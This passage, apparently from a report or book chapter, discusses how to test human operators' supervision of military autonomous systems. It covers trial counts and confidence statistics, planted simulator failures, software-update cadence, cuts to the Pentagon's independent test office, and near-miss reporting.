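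For an earlier chapter, Verhagen asked five experts how to score such supervision. They cared most about the hit rate, the share of necessary interventions that the person actually made. Unnecessary interventions worried them less, though on the illustrative road these would take up time the operator doesn't have. They also warned that one outcome proves little, since a person in full control can make a mistake and a careless person can be lucky. Verhagen therefore recommends many trials, followed by interviews about why each miss happened. An operator who missed a decision because of too much information needs a simpler display, but one who didn't recognise a moral problem needs training.

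The last experiment suggests that an evaluator who only watches recordings of a crew could easily reach a different verdict from the crew. Four people who worked with a robot that proposed and explained its next destinations liked it very much. Another 26 who watched a video of it rated it worse than ordinary remote control on workload, situation awareness and usability. The two groups also answered different kinds of questions, so the video may not be the whole explanation.

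### How many trials are enough

Suppose a crew completes 300 simulated handovers and misses none. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean run would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ = about 4.9%

So the testers can claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1%. The number of trials needed grows quickly as the claim gets stronger, or if something goes wrong.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
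|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 5% | about 60 | about 95 |
| Miss rate below 1% | about 300 | about 475 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,750 |

A miss rate of 1% is not very reassuring. If a mission has ten handovers, almost one mission in ten would include a miss.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which they aren't if the same few people do all of them. If one operator in ten never notices a certain kind of lost link, and ten operators do 30 trials each, there is a 35% chance that none of them has this weakness. The testers would then see 300 perfect trials and claim a miss rate below 1%, when the rate across the force is 10%. Thirty operators doing ten trials each would cut that chance to about 4%.

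Testers can plant failures in a simulator to measure how crews handle rare events. If links fail in one mission out of 50, it would take about 15,000 real missions to see 300 failures, but testers can cause all 300 in the simulator. If the crew misses fewer than 1% of them, the risk that a link fails and the crew misses it is below one in 5,000 missions. This estimate assumes that links keep failing once in 50 missions, and an enemy with a good jammer could make them fail every time. It also doesn't cover failures that nobody thought to plant.

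Software updates are a harder problem. If each trial takes 20 minutes, 300 trials take 100 hours, or about 17 working days on one simulator running six hours a day. If a new version arrives every three weeks, it replaces the old one before testers have finished. Spreading the 300 trials over six versions gives each version only 50, enough to claim a miss rate below about 6%. Testers can combine the results only if no update changed anything that matters for a handover, which is difficult to know in advance.

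More simulators would help, and so would replaying thousands of recorded flags through each new version overnight to check whether its classifications, alarms or offers have changed. Replays can't show how a crew responds to those changes, so people still have to test any version that alters what the crew sees or is asked to do. The best remedy is probably to update less often. The drones that only watch the road could get new software every few weeks, while the battery's version stays the same for several months.

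GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, has recommended involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, using detailed computer models of the equipment and getting continuing input from users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations on testing policy. According to a letter released by Senator Warren's office in August (2026), the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of them.

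### Who should do the testing

Developers have to test their own system, but they shouldn't be the only ones to test it, because they naturally plant failures they have already thought of. Someone else, but not the commander who wants more launchers found, should choose the failures, keep them secret from the developers and recruit crews who had no part in the design.

In the United States, this kind of independence depends heavily on one Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. It oversees tests of weapons in realistic conditions and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam.

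In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered a reorganisation that cut the office's civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to the Warren letter. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 posts by January 2026, a small recovery. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The two-thirds budget cut that the Arms Control Association reported would weaken the office further, at the same time as the Senate draft would give it autonomous weapons to test.

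The defence secretary justified the cuts by saying that the office performed "redundant, nonessential" functions and slowed the delivery of good weapons, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reports. In his order, he put the savings at more than $300 million a year, but the two members of Congress who signed the letter were still asking in August for the analysis behind that figure. Soldiers can die waiting for a weapon that works, but the faster routes get little independent oversight. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast track were on the office's list in February.

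Outsiders can now check less of the Pentagon's weapons testing than before. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's testing office has removed all its public reports from its website. Tests of human control will often have to stay partly secret, because an enemy could exploit the alarm limits. An army could still publish how many trials it ran, how many crews took part, and how many handovers the crews missed.

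### Learning from near misses

Once a system is in service, disasters are too rare to show whether it is getting worse, but near misses are more common. In the illustrative mission, for example, an operator might confirm a crane lorry and cancel seconds later, or a battery might refuse an order because the register names someone else.

Suppose a force carries out 1,000 handovers a month. One in 200 leads to a near miss and one in 10,000 to a wrong strike. Then an update doubles both rates. Over the next three months the force should expect about 30 near misses instead of 15, which somebody would probably notice. The expected number of wrong strikes rises from 0.3 to 0.6, so there would most likely be none either way.

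The count depends on people reporting. A rise may mean only that crews have become more honest, and a commander who punishes the first few reports will soon have a low count because crews have stopped reporting. The system should automatically log what it can detect, such as refused and cancelled orders. Crews then need to report only what it can't detect, such as nearly confirming a lorry as a target but stopping because of a colleague's remark. They should also report alarms that made them hold fire for no good reason, which would help the commander set the alarm limit.

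Near-miss reports cover only the mistakes that somebody caught. If a target entry is ten years out of date and every reviewer believes it, the error goes unreported until after the strike. A unit should therefore also select past approvals at random, including uneventful ones, and have a new reviewer check them without time pressure. If the unit checks 300 and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of its approvals contain errors that a careful second check would detect.
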